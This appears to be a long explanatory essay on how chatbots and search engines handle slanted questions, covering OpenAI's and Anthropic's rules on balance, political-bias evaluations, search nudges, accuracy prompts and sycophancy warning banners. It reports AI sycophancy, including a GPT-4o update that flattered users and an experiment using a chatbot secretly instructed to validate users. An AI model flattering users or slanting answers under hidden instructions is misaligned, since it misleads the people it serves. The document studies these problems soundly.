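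OpenAI's rules have a weakness in that they rank developers' instructions above users'. A company could build a chatbot on OpenAI's model and instruct it to argue for nuclear power. Visitors who asked for both sides might not get them or know why. OpenAI acknowledges that users may be unaware of such instructions, and relies on competition between developers and on its usage policies to limit abuse. This arrangement fails the standard for user control because users can't see or decline the slant. OpenAI makes a stronger promise about ChatGPT itself, saying it will never use its own system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity.

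Anthropic also distinguishes three "principals" for Claude: the company itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. Operators can adjust the default of balance, but the ranking is looser than OpenAI's, since users keep some protections that no operator can remove. Anthropic treats honesty as close to absolute, while OpenAI makes it a default that an explicit instruction can override. Either chatbot could play a flatterer in a story, but Claude shouldn't sincerely tell users that a bad plan is good, even if they ask it to.

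### The nuclear question asked three ways

OpenAI's default is for its chatbot to describe the significant views fairly, make the best case for each, and give them space in proportion to their acceptance and the evidence behind them. OpenAI's example answer to a neutral question, "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?", has a paragraph for each side. If someone types only "why is nuclear energy bad", which asks just for faults, it is less clear how far the answer should go beyond them.

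The section on sycophancy nearly settles this. OpenAI writes that the facts in an answer "should not differ based on how the user's question is phrased". On a strict reading, "why is nuclear energy bad" and "why is nuclear energy good" should produce the same facts, which would largely solve the problem of narrow queries. A looser reading is that the rule only forbids changing the facts to please the user, so a list of genuine faults would be allowed. The rule on honesty supports the strict reading, because it counts deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a lie of omission.

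Another of OpenAI's examples favours restraint. When a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, OpenAI approves a warm yes and rejects a version that adds thoughts on the nation's unfinished work as heavy-handed. The easiest way to satisfy all of these rules is to list the faults of nuclear power and then briefly mention its merits. But such an answer resembles the ChatGPT answers in Leung and Urminsky's experiments, where a caveat did not stop opinions from following the query.

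Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on genuinely contested questions, use neutral language, and not volunteer its own opinions on divisive issues. It also tells Claude not to flatter people or give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy. Under these rules too, a plain question about the faults of nuclear power should get an answer that covers more than the faults, but Claude judges how much more to include.

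If the user instead writes "argue only against nuclear energy", both chatbots should do so. When a user asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, the response OpenAI approves contains no counterargument, and OpenAI counts a refusal as a violation. It even wants the model to write an argument that Stalin was a good leader, though with a reminder that his regime killed millions.

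Anthropic reaches a similar result through its honesty rules, which cover only sincere statements. A persuasive essay is a "performative assertion", which both parties know doesn't express the writer's own view. Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that playing devil's advocate is another example. Claude may add a caveat that the essay isn't its considered opinion, but the student preparing for a school debate gets a usable speech with or without one.

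The third way is a standing instruction. A user could write "I oppose nuclear power, so give me only the arguments against it" in ChatGPT's custom instructions. This request is explicit, and the 2025 Model Spec lets users customise the model to match their preferred viewpoints. However, OpenAI also promises that customisation and personalisation in ChatGPT will never override principles above the guideline level, which include objectivity. OpenAI probably means this promise to restrict what it and outside developers do, not what users request for themselves, which would make the two passages compatible.

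Memory is harder to classify than a written instruction. The October 2026 version has a new subsection on how memories and past conversations should inform the model's understanding of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). If ChatGPT remembers that someone opposes nuclear power, it could choose arguments that are new to them, or it could leave out arguments they dislike. The user would have trouble telling which it had done.

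Anthropic's constitution is less definite about standing requests for one side. It gives users some freedom to adjust Claude's defaults, but Claude has to judge whether a request serves the person making it. A debating student's request clearly does, but reasonable readers could disagree about someone who wants only one side of every political question for years.

### Questions that shouldn't get a balanced answer

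A rule that chatbots must always present two sides would create false balance by making settled questions look open. Both companies try to prevent this. OpenAI wants evidence-based answers to questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" and a clear statement that slavery and genocide are wrong. It also warns against "false neutrality". In its example, a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. OpenAI considers yes the right answer and a survey of perspectives a violation.

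Anthropic wants Claude to be reticent mainly on questions, such as the ethics of abortion, where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. When the evidence is clear, as it is for the shape of the Earth, Claude should say so even if some people won't like it.

Mowshowitz argues that many of the new examples in the October 2026 Model Spec are too easy to be of much help, because their answers are so overdetermined that they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Nuclear power is a difficult case because the question mixes facts with values. There is a clear factual answer to whether it causes fewer deaths than coal per unit of electricity, but the decision to build more reactors also depends on costs, the alternatives, and how people feel about leaving waste to later generations. A good answer would be firm about the death rate and balanced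 about the decision, so the model has to separate these parts of the question before it can apply the rule.

OpenAI's instruction to give views space according to both their acceptance and their evidence is also hard to apply when the two diverge. If most people in a country believed that nuclear plants were deadlier than coal plants, that view would merit plenty of space based on its acceptance but very little based on the evidence. The instruction doesn't specify which should count for more, though the separate rule on factual questions suggests that evidence should.

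Some motivated queries contain a false claim, such as "why does nuclear power emit more carbon than coal?" The chatbot needs to correct the claim first. In an update on 18 August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises (*Model Release Notes*).

### How the companies measure balance

In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic describes a test that uses pairs of prompts making the same request from opposing political positions. One prompt might ask for an essay on why a health care law works, and the other for an essay on why it doesn't. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. A version of Claude then graded the two answers on whether they were equally helpful and detailed, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused.

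Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent on even-handedness, followed by xAI's Grok 4 at 96, Claude Opus 4.1 at 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94, OpenAI's GPT-5 at 89 and Meta's Llama 4 at 66. The top four are too close to rank confidently. All of these models are now old, so the scores are more useful for understanding the test than for judging today's chatbots.

A high score for even-handedness would not show that a chatbot handles motivated queries well. If it gives opponents of nuclear power a fierce essay against it and supporters an equally fierce essay for it, it counts as perfectly even-handed by this measure, even though each user has seen only one side. The score for acknowledging opposing views is more relevant, and it was much lower, at 46 percent for Opus 4.1 and 28 percent for Sonnet 4.5. Even that score is hard to interpret, because many prompts asked for a persuasive piece, and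 a user who asks for one may want the other side left out.

The test could also reward false balance. If the evidence on a topic favours one side, an honest pair of answers should be unequal, and the test might count that against the model.

Grading is another source of doubt. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader. The largest disagreement concerned Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed even though one, while polite and neutral, didn't do what the user had asked. Anthropic acknowledged that political bias has no agreed definition, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

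*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) varied the slant of the question instead, which makes its test more useful for studying narrow queries. The test used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with versions of each question worded from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. A model then scored the answers from 0 to 1 on five faults: presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason.

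The answers stayed close to objective when the wording was neutral or slightly slanted, but showed moderate bias when it was emotionally charged. Charged liberal prompts had the largest effect. GPT-5 scored about 30 percent better than earlier models. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's actual responses showed signs of political bias, but that figure is low partly because few conversations are about politics. The share of slanted political questions that received biased answers would be more informative.

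OpenAI left web search out of its test because search depends on separate systems for finding and choosing sources. This is a serious gap, since a narrow query can retrieve pages that distort the answer even if the model summarises them fairly. Both tests also focus on left-right politics. This isn't surprising, because Anthropic published its results while the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) noted. But the tests would miss motivated queries that aren't political, such as those from a person who hopes to hear that their diet is healthy or that their ex was to blame.

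In March 2026 OpenAI released a broader test, described in Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), with example scenarios that cover as much of the Model Spec as possible. OpenAI reports that compliance has improved from model to model, though a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of 16 models from six developers, found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent even when a developer's own models did the judging. It also notes that an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic even though the Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy. Critics can hold a company to a written rule, but the rule doesn't guarantee that the model will comply.

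### Does an override preserve choice?

People tend to keep whatever option comes preselected. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 in Cohen's d. If half of a group would select an option themselves, an effect of that size means about three quarters would end up with it if it were the default. The results varied a lot. Several studies found no significant effect, and in two, people moved away from the default. Defaults had more influence when people took them as a recommendation or as something they already had.

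These studies mostly counted which option people ended up with. They can suggest how many users would leave balanced answers switched on, but not how many would change their minds after reading one. The best evidence on changing minds is still Leung and Urminsky's chatbot experiment with hidden instructions.

Companies publish little about how many people change a chatbot's settings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in August 2025 that fewer than 1 percent of free users had been using reasoning models on a given day. These models generate extended reasoning before answering, and users had to select them. Once GPT-5 began choosing for users, the figure rose to 7 percent. For paying subscribers, it rose from 7 to 24 percent. Choosing a model is quite different from choosing a point of view, but these figures suggest that most people keep the default settings.

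So a balanced default would reach most users even if all of them could change it. Whether that respects their choice depends on why they keep the default. Some will have seen a balanced answer and liked it, while others won't know they can ask for anything else. Usage figures can't separate the two groups. A company could learn more by ending some answers with a short offer, such as "I can also give you only the arguments against", and counting how many people accept. OpenAI's approved answer on whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder includes a similar offer of more information on either option.

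A chatbot override also differs from a menu setting because the user can type it as part of the question. "List only the problems with nuclear energy" takes hardly more effort than "why is nuclear energy bad", and it gives the model an explicit instruction. This helps users stay in control, but it also means that the people most determined to hear one side can get it most easily. The default mainly affects people who ask slanted questions out of habit. They are probably most of the people who ask such questions, since few of Leung and Urminsky's participants said they were looking for confirmation.

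### Asking in advance to be challenged

Users can also override the default to have their assumptions challenged more strongly. A user who knows that they tend to ask leading questions could write a standing instruction such as "when my question assumes an answer, start with the best evidence against it". This is a form of what the philosopher Samuli Reijula and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig call self-nudging in *Self-nudging and the citizen choice architect* (2022). People who self-nudge redesign their own surroundings to make it easier to choose what they themselves think is good for them, for instance by moving tempting food to the back of the fridge.

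OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules both let users ask for more opposition. OpenAI's approved response to "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." is a list of arguments for taxes, and Anthropic lets users ask Claude for blunt or harsh feedback. According to OpenAI's release notes, ChatGPT's ready-made personalisation settings cover style, warmth and emoji use, so anyone who wants more opposition has to ask for it in their own words.

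OpenAI's ranking of instructions determines how well such a self-nudge holds. The following examples assume that ChatGPT gives custom instructions the same authority as the user's later messages. If the user types "why is nuclear energy bad", the question doesn't contradict the standing instruction, so ChatGPT should still start with the opposing evidence. If the user types "skip that and just give me the faults", ChatGPT should follow the later message. The instruction therefore still applies when the user asks a careless question, but the user can deliberately override it. This is a good compromise for someone who wants help with a habit, but it would be of little use to someone who wanted a commitment they couldn't break.

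Where the user puts the instruction may also matter. In very long conversations, ChatGPT drops some of the earlier text, favouring what is newest and most relevant, and the user may not notice. A request to be challenged typed at the start of a chat could be lost this way, so it is probably safer in the settings.

An instruction that users write themselves, asking the chatbot for counterevidence, leaves them more clearly in control than anything else these rules permit. The timing may also help, because the instruction is in place before the answer appears, and the experiments Kunda reviewed suggest that a reason to be careful helps only if people have it before they see the evidence. The limitation is that people who write such an instruction already want to be accurate. Most people in Leung and Urminsky's survey liked the idea of a "Search Broadly" button, but that takes much less effort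 than writing an instruction and leaving it on when the answers become annoying.

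## Friction prompts: warnings and hidden results in search, and pauses before sharing

A friction prompt slows the user down without changing the answer. The Delft University of Technology group that objected to search nudges for making some results harder to reach had tried such a nudge itself. Its experiments provide some of the most direct evidence on whether a pause makes searching less one-sided. Far more evidence comes from social media, where researchers and platforms have tried to get people to think before they share a story.

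### Warnings on results that agree with the user

Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2024), in *Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics*, ran two preregistered experiments, with 282 and 307 participants. Participants gave their opinions on four questions, such as whether milk is healthy and whether students should wear school uniforms. Each then got a page of 12 search results on a question they had a definite opinion about, with six results on each side in random order. Participants didn't type a query, so the experiments tested how people choose among results, not how they word their searches.

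On some pages, four of the six results that agreed with the participant carried a warning about confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already thinks. The warning suggested choosing another result and linked to the Wikipedia article on confirmation bias. In one version, it also covered the result until the participant clicked a button stating that they were aware of the risk. Other participants saw the warnings on four random results, which showed what happens when a system misjudges the user.

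A warning is a reflective nudge, because it gives people a reason to think again. Hiding a result is an automatic nudge, because it can work on people who open whatever takes least effort without thinking about it. The first experiment always combined the two, so it couldn't separate their effects. The second added pages with warnings but no hidden results.

| What participants saw | Share of clicks on agreeing results, first experiment | Share of clicks on agreeing results, second experiment |
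|---|---|---|
| Ordinary page | 58% | 53% |
| Warnings on agreeing results | not tested | 41% |
| Warnings on agreeing results, which were also hidden | 34% | 34% |
| Warnings on random results, which were also hidden | 55% | 56% |

In both experiments, the gap between the ordinary page and the one that hid agreeing results was too large to be plausibly due to chance. But half of the results on every page agreed with the participant, so someone clicking at random would score 50 percent. The 58 percent in the first experiment is therefore only a mild lean towards agreement, and the 53 percent in the second is too close to 50 to count as a lean. Hiding agreeing results did more than remove this bias, because it got people to read mostly the other side. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much opposing material people should read, and that it probably depends on what they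 already know.

The second experiment found no effect on attitudes (p = .18). Participants' opinions softened by 0.84 points on a seven-point scale, but people who clicked on nothing also softened by about a point. Most of the softening probably had little to do with reading, because the researchers had recruited people with strong opinions, and someone who starts at the end of a scale can only stay there or move toward the middle when asked again.

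### How strong is the case against hiding?

Rieger and colleagues conclude that search engines should avoid hiding results and should use visible warnings if they intervene at all. One reason is that hiding reduced clicks on whatever it covered, including results that did not agree with the participant, so a company could use it to steer people away from anything it wanted them to miss. Another is that 56 percent of the participants shown hidden results in the second experiment never revealed any. The researchers suspect that many of them ignored the warnings, in which case hiding changed what they read without making them think about it.

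They also point out that this problem differs from misinformation, which platforms developed the technique to counter. A platform that hides a false story has a fairly clear idea of what people should avoid, but an accurate article about school uniforms isn't bad just because the reader agrees with it.

The evidence for preferring warnings is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Rieger and colleagues say that warnings alone reduced clicks when placed on agreeing results but not on random ones, as if people had noticed that the random warnings were mistaken. But the test of whether hiding made a bigger difference on random results than on agreeing ones gave p = .02, which missed the threshold of .005 that the researchers had set because they were testing ten hypotheses. A strict threshold also makes real effects easier to miss, especially with only 53 to 67 people in each group, so the claim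 could well be true, but it needs another experiment.

Rieger and colleagues also don't report a separate test of warnings alone (41 percent) against the ordinary page (53 percent). A rough calculation from the published averages and standard errors suggests that a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 50, which is encouraging but would also miss the threshold.

The 56 percent is ambiguous too. Participants opened fewer than three results on average, and someone who picked three of the 12 at random would miss all four hidden ones about a quarter of the time. Others may have read the warning and followed its advice to choose something else, but the records don't distinguish them from people who never read it.

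A better argument against hiding results, which doesn't depend on these figures, is that people need to see a result's title and excerpt to judge whether the warning fits. This matters because the researchers had asked participants what they thought, whereas a real search engine would have to guess from the query or past searches and would often be wrong. It might infer that the student preparing a speech against nuclear power opposes nuclear power, and hide the articles the student needs.

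A plain warning does well by the standard of control used so far, since users can see it, ignore it and still read everything. When results are hidden, users can see that they are and can reveal them with one click. However, that click requires them to declare something about their own bias, which is slightly humiliating when they only want to read an article.

Participants showed little sign of resistance, rating all versions of the page about equally useful and easy to use. Those who did well on a short test of reflective thinking rated the pages with warnings on results that agreed with them about half a point less useful than the ordinary page, on a seven-point scale, but this comparison was unplanned. The experiments could also have missed some resistance, because the researchers excluded 137 people from the first and 141 from the second for spending less than a minute on the results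 page or clicking on nothing. Those excluded would include anyone annoyed enough by the warnings to rush through.

### Making people humbler before they search

Another approach is to change the searcher instead of the results. Bredius (2023), in *Boosting Intellectual Humility to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search*, argues that old habits tend to return when a nudge is removed, whereas a boost should stay with people across settings. The Delft group chose to boost intellectual humility, the awareness that one's knowledge is limited and one's beliefs may be wrong.

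Rieger, Bredius and colleagues (2024), in *From Potential to Practice*, first tested three short boosts on 240 people. One described intellectual humility and its benefits, another had people fill in a questionnaire about their own humility, and the third did both. People's ratings of their own humility about the topic then rose by 0.33, 0.20 and 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, while those of a control group that filled in a questionnaire about technology hardly changed. These gains are modest, and self-ratings are easy to raise, since anyone who has just read about the benefits of humility has an obvious reason to claim more of it.

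In the main experiment, 299 people received one of the boosts or none and then searched for information on a topic they felt strongly about. The boosts made no detectable difference (p = .81). Results that agreed with the person's view made up 32 to 38 percent of clicks in every group, and people who had received a boost didn't read for longer, open more pages or look further down the list. The researchers had planned to test whether the effects lasted into later searches, but dropped this when they found none.

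There may have been little bias to remove. The results alternated between agreeing, opposing and neutral ones, so random clicking would also have put about a third of clicks on agreeing results. Rieger and colleagues also suggest that people returned to their usual habits because the page resembled an ordinary search engine. When asked why they had clicked on particular results, 57 participants said they had followed the ranking, and only nine (3 percent) said they had chosen results they agreed with. That share is even lower than the share of Leung and Urminsky's participants who said they had worded their searches to confirm a belief. A hundred gave reasons that suggested humility, such as wanting to see both sides, but such reasons were somewhat less common among people who had received a boost.

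A comparison the researchers hadn't planned may be more useful than the boosts. Results that agreed with the participant attracted 26 percent of clicks when the top result was neutral, compared with 41 percent when the top result agreed with the participant and 38 percent when it disagreed. The researchers want to see this finding repeated. If it holds up, a search engine could put a neutral overview of nuclear power first and keep all the other results available, though few users would notice that it had done so.

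Humility itself may also be less effective than it sounds. Gollwitzer (2024) reports in *Intellectual humility as a tool to combat false beliefs* that humility did not directly predict whether people moved away from false beliefs.

### A chatbot that answers with questions

If a boost wears off before people start searching, one remedy is to put it beside the search results. Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, built a chatbot that coached people in evaluating sources instead of answering their questions. It taught habits such as lateral reading, which means leaving a page to find out what others say about its source.

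The 261 participants each researched one of three medical questions, such as whether traction helps lower back pain. One group had ordinary search results. Another also had an AI summary above the results, and the researchers had instructed the AI to give the wrong answer. The last group had the same wrong summary and the coach.

| What participants had | Answered correctly | Opened at least one result |
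|---|---|---|
| Ordinary results | 65.9% | 85.2% |
| Ordinary results and a wrong AI summary | 43.2% | 64.2% |
| Ordinary results, a wrong AI summary and the coach | 52.2% | 42.4% |

The coached group was 14 points behind the group with ordinary results, and its 9-point lead over the group with the summary alone could easily be due to chance. Bink and colleagues suggest that the coach may have helped people resist the wrong summary, but this seems a generous reading, since it relies on the 14-point gap not being statistically significant.

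The coach's main problem was that it took time people might have spent reading. Nearly everyone in that group used it, mostly before searching, and the conversations averaged about three minutes. More than half then opened no results. Across the whole experiment, people who opened a result answered correctly 62 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for those who didn't. Careful people may be more likely both to open results and to answer correctly, but the coach taught people to check sources and left them checking fewer, which is a flaw in its design.

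Some participants liked being made to think. One said the coach "made me question myself, which was good". Others wanted an answer, and one told the coach, "if i knew that i wouldnt need you". This complaint is fair under the standard for control, because the coach never gave people what they had asked for. One participant suggested fixing this with an option to make the coach answer. Most people might choose that option straight away, but they would still have seen the offer of help.

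The experiment also found a bias toward yes answers, which is not mentioned in any humility exercise. Of the clicks on results whose excerpts gave a plain yes or no, 97 percent went to a yes, though excerpts saying yes were only about twice as common. Participants did very well on whether melatonin helps with jet lag, where the right answer is yes, and badly on the two questions where it is no. They treated "Does traction help?" rather like a narrow query, though it isn't obviously one.

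### Pausing before sharing

Research on sharing is larger and closer to real life. The 2022 review *How can we combat online misinformation?* uses "friction" for prompts that appear when someone is about to post. The best-studied kind is the accuracy prompt, which reminds people to consider whether something is true. In a typical experiment, participants judge whether one unrelated headline is accurate and then say how likely they would be to share a series of true and false headlines. The prompt doesn't tell them which headlines are true, so nobody at the platform has to decide.

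Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, combined 20 experiments by their own group, with 26,863 participants. Accuracy prompts lowered people's willingness to share false headlines from about 0.34 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, a fall of 10 percent, and had no significant effect on true ones. Without a prompt, people were only 0.053 more willing to share true headlines than false ones, and the prompts added 0.038 to that gap, an increase of 72 percent. Both percentages are correct, but the 10 percent figure gives a better idea of how many fewer false stories people would share.

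An independent team had mixed success repeating one of the group's earlier experiments, on headlines about COVID-19. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, found no effect among their first 701 participants (p = .67). Following a plan made in advance, they recruited 882 more, and the combined group showed an effect about half the size of the original (p = .017). That p-value isn't corrected for testing twice, which makes a false positive more likely. The original experiment had mainly made people more willing to share true headlines, while the repeat made them less willing to share false ones.

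Trials on real platforms have found small effects. Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, tested accuracy reminders delivered as advertisements to 33 million Facebook users. Among those who had shared misinformation the week before, the chance of sharing any in the hour after seeing the ad fell by 2.6 percent. If 1,000 of these people would otherwise have shared misinformation in that hour, about 974 still did. On a platform with billions of users, this may be worth the cost of an ad, which users can easily ignore.

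*Battling the coronavirus ‘infodemic’ among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria* describes an experiment on Facebook Messenger in which accuracy nudges reduced the sharing of misinformation by 4.9 percent, or 2.3 percentage points. Warning flags and suggestions of related articles had no effect, and the estimates were precise enough to make a large effect unlikely. That is a bad sign for designs that place a link to an opposing view next to a one-sided answer, although the experiment measured what people chose to share, not what they believed.

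Prompts that demand more of people tend to reduce the sharing of true stories as well as false ones. In *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation* (2021), asking people why they thought a headline was true or false reduced the sharing of false headlines by 27 percent and of true ones by 14 percent. In *Good news or bad news?*, a prompt telling high school students that positive stories were more likely to be misinformation made them less willing to share false stories and, to a lesser extent, true ones. The researchers consider this acceptable because misinformation does more harm. It would be harder to accept in search, where discouraging good questions is a serious drawback.

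Twitter, now X, tried a different prompt, asking people who were about to retweet an article they hadn't opened whether they wanted to read it first. The company reported in 2020 that people opened articles 40 percent more often after seeing the prompt. This is a large change for one easily dismissed question, but the figure is the company's own, and opening an article isn't the same as reading it. The prompt is also unusually respectful of users, because it contains no judgement of them or the article, only a reminder that they haven't opened it, which they can hardly dispute.

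### Do nudges work on average?

These small effects are easier to interpret alongside a dispute about nudges in general. In *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies, on subjects from food to finance, and found an average Cohen's d of 0.43. They also found signs of publication bias, the tendency for studies that find an effect to be published more often than those that don't. In a reply later that year, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a method that averages over several models of which results go unpublished. The estimate fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14.

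A true effect close to the second number could produce the first. Suppose that a nudge has a true effect of 0.1, and that many teams test it with 50 people in each group. With groups this small, a result has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant. Only about 7 teams in 100 would be lucky enough to get one that large, and if only they published, every published study would report an effect of about 0.4 or more.

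Maier and colleagues found that effects varied a great deal between studies, so some nudges may work well despite the corrected average, while many do nothing. An average over cafeteria layouts and pension forms is also a poor guide to how well a warning on a search result works. Still, the dispute is a good reason to doubt a striking result from a small published study until someone repeats it.

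The evidence on accuracy prompts is less exposed to this problem than most. Pennycook and Rand included all their group's relevant experiments from 2017 to 2020, published or not, and the Facebook trial was so large that its result is unlikely to be due to chance. The Delft group's experiments were small, but the researchers preregistered them and published their failures. The effect of hiding agreeing results also appeared twice, with different search results the second time.

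### From sharing to asking

Accuracy prompts assume that most people would rather not share falsehoods but aren't thinking about accuracy when they share. If most narrow queries come from habit, as the evidence on search terms suggests, a reminder might help with searches too. But someone who types "why is nuclear energy bad" may already believe they are trying to find out the truth, and asking "Is this accurate?" makes little sense before they have an answer to judge. They have probably overlooked the slant of their question, so a useful prompt has to point to that. Asking people to imagine having searched for the opposite does this, and it halved the effect of the wording in Leung and Urminsky's experiment.

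Motivated queries are harder to counter with accuracy prompts, because people under Kunda's illusion of objectivity can think they don't need the reminder. Pennycook and Rand found that prompts worked about equally well across the political spectrum, but better on people who were more reflective and attentive, who perhaps need them least. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* adds that nobody knows how well prompts work on the small number of people who share the most misinformation, because surveys may not reach those people. The people most determined to confirm a belief could be similarly hard to reach.

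Pauses are also more of a burden in search. Someone who decides not to share a story loses almost nothing, but a pause in search delays the answer the user came for, perhaps dozens of times a day. A chatbot could limit its prompts to slanted questions on contested topics, though it would still sometimes interrupt the student with a speech to write. A single question such as "Arguments against, or an overview?" handles this better than a warning, because the student can click the first option and get what they need.

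Twitter's read-first prompt may carry over best to chatbots, if it comes after the answer. A chatbot could tell a user who is about to copy its case against nuclear power that they haven't opened any of the sources. It wouldn't have to delay the answer or guess the user's opinions, and the prompt would apply equally to answers on either side. But the prompt wouldn't help if the sources all leaned the same way, so the chatbot would also need to look for some that don't.

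## Confidence labels and warnings that a chatbot may be flattering the user

A label can describe a claim or its source. When a chatbot lists the faults of nuclear power, a claim label might mark the point about building costs as well established and another point as disputed, or put "80% confident" beside each one. A source label describes the chatbot itself, such as a notice that it may agree with users even when they are wrong. Claim labels help readers tell strong points from weak ones, but a source label applies to the whole answer, so readers must decide for themselves how much of it to discount.

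Confidence labels and flattery warnings both do well at leaving users in control, as plain warnings on search results do, because users can see them, ignore them and still read everything they asked for. Flattery warnings are also easy to add, since a company can put a banner above a chatbot without changing how the model behaves.

### A banner above a flattering chatbot

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested source labels on people with a personal stake in the answer. Each of the 2,610 participants in the final sample had been in an ambiguous dispute, such as one about excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally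 acceptable. It also had instructions not to suggest any action, such as apologising, unless the user asked about it.

One group saw no label, and the other three saw a banner that stayed above the chat. The first stated only that the chatbot was AI, not human. The second warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third repeated this warning and added that such behaviour harms people's relationships and well-being. The table gives the differences from the group without a label, in Cohen's d.

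| Outcome | AI notice | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | none detected | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | none detected | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | none detected | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | none detected | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling of being in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

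The flattery warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less, but none of the differences in the last two rows is statistically significant. About 55 percent of the time, a randomly chosen person who saw the shorter warning would have less moral trust in the chatbot than a randomly chosen person who saw no label. If the warning had no effect, the figure would be 50 percent. Some of the smaller effects only just reached significance, and the researchers tested many outcomes. The published p-values for the longer warning also look too small for groups of about 650 people.

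The AI notice had no detectable effect on any outcome. Ibrahim and colleagues describe such notices as the focus of recent legislative proposals on the social use of AI, citing California's SB 243 on companion chatbots and New York's S9051B on companion features considered unsafe for minors. The experiment is a limited test of such laws because most participants were aged 25 to 44, and people who join a study to chat with an AI presumably know that it is one. A reminder might do more for a teenager who has confided in the same companion for months. But it seems unlikely to counter flattery, because users can know that an adviser is a machine without realizing that it is biased in their favor. Some might even expect a machine to be more impartial than a friend.

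### How firm is the finding of no effect?

The paper's title is more definite than its results. Before the experiment, the researchers set a Cohen's d of 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter. They would conclude that a warning had no meaningful benefit only if the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, stopped short of 0.15 in the helpful direction. For the feeling of being in the right, the intervals for the two flattery warnings reached −0.19 and −0.20, so by that rule the experiment neither established a benefit nor ruled one out. For willingness to repair the conflict, the longer warning met the condition for no meaningful benefit, with an interval that reached only +0.09, but the shorter one, at +0.17, did not.

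The contrast between what people thought of the chatbot and what they thought of themselves is also less clear than it looks. The longer warning lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's feeling of being in the right by 0.09. Only the first drop is statistically significant, but the two are nearly equal, and Ibrahim and colleagues don't report testing whether they differ. The contrast is clearer between moral trust, which fell by 0.16, and willingness to repair the conflict, which hardly changed.

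A bigger limitation is that every participant talked to the flattering chatbot. Earlier experiments had compared flattering chatbots with others and found that flattery made people less willing to make amends, but this one had no neutral chatbot, so it couldn't measure how much the flattery had influenced people. A reduction of 0.09 in people's feeling of being in the right would be nearly half of the effect if flattery had raised that feeling by 0.2, but only a tenth if flattery had raised it by 0.9.

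The outcomes were also people's own ratings straight after a single conversation, so nobody knows who went on to apologise. Still, the results suggest that a banner alone may not be enough. Ibrahim and colleagues add that *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026) found much the same in political discussions, where warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI causes.

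### Why people might distrust the chatbot and keep its verdict

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warnings affect people's considered judgment of the chatbot, while flattery works through feelings. None of the banners made people feel less understood, validated or cared for. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that most people preferred a flattering AI because it made them feel understood. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite 2010 research in which flattery still influenced people who recognised it as insincere. Their explanation fits the results well, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

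Another possibility is that people think the warning applies to somebody else. In what psychologists call the third-person effect, people accept that a bias is common but doubt that they have it. A banner saying that a chatbot "may" flatter users makes this easy, because a user who is sure they are right can conclude that this time the chatbot agrees for good reason.

Lastly, the researchers suggest that a warning gives people a false sense of understanding how the chatbot works, which could make them rely on it more. This seems the least convincing of their three suggestions, since people who saw the flattery warnings trusted the chatbot less.

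There is also a limit to what a warning could achieve even with a perfectly rational user. Suppose someone is 70 percent sure they were right to leave a friend out of a party. They think an honest adviser would agree with them 80 percent of the time if they were right and 30 percent of the time if they were wrong. If the adviser agrees, Bayes' rule gives a new belief of

0.7 × 0.8 ÷ (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.86

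If they learn that the adviser agrees with everyone, its agreement carries no information and their belief should go back to 70 percent. If they think there is an even chance that the adviser is a flatterer, which is closer to what "may agree" conveys, their belief should be 76 percent. So a warning that works perfectly only returns people to their original opinion, without giving them any evidence about how the friend felt.

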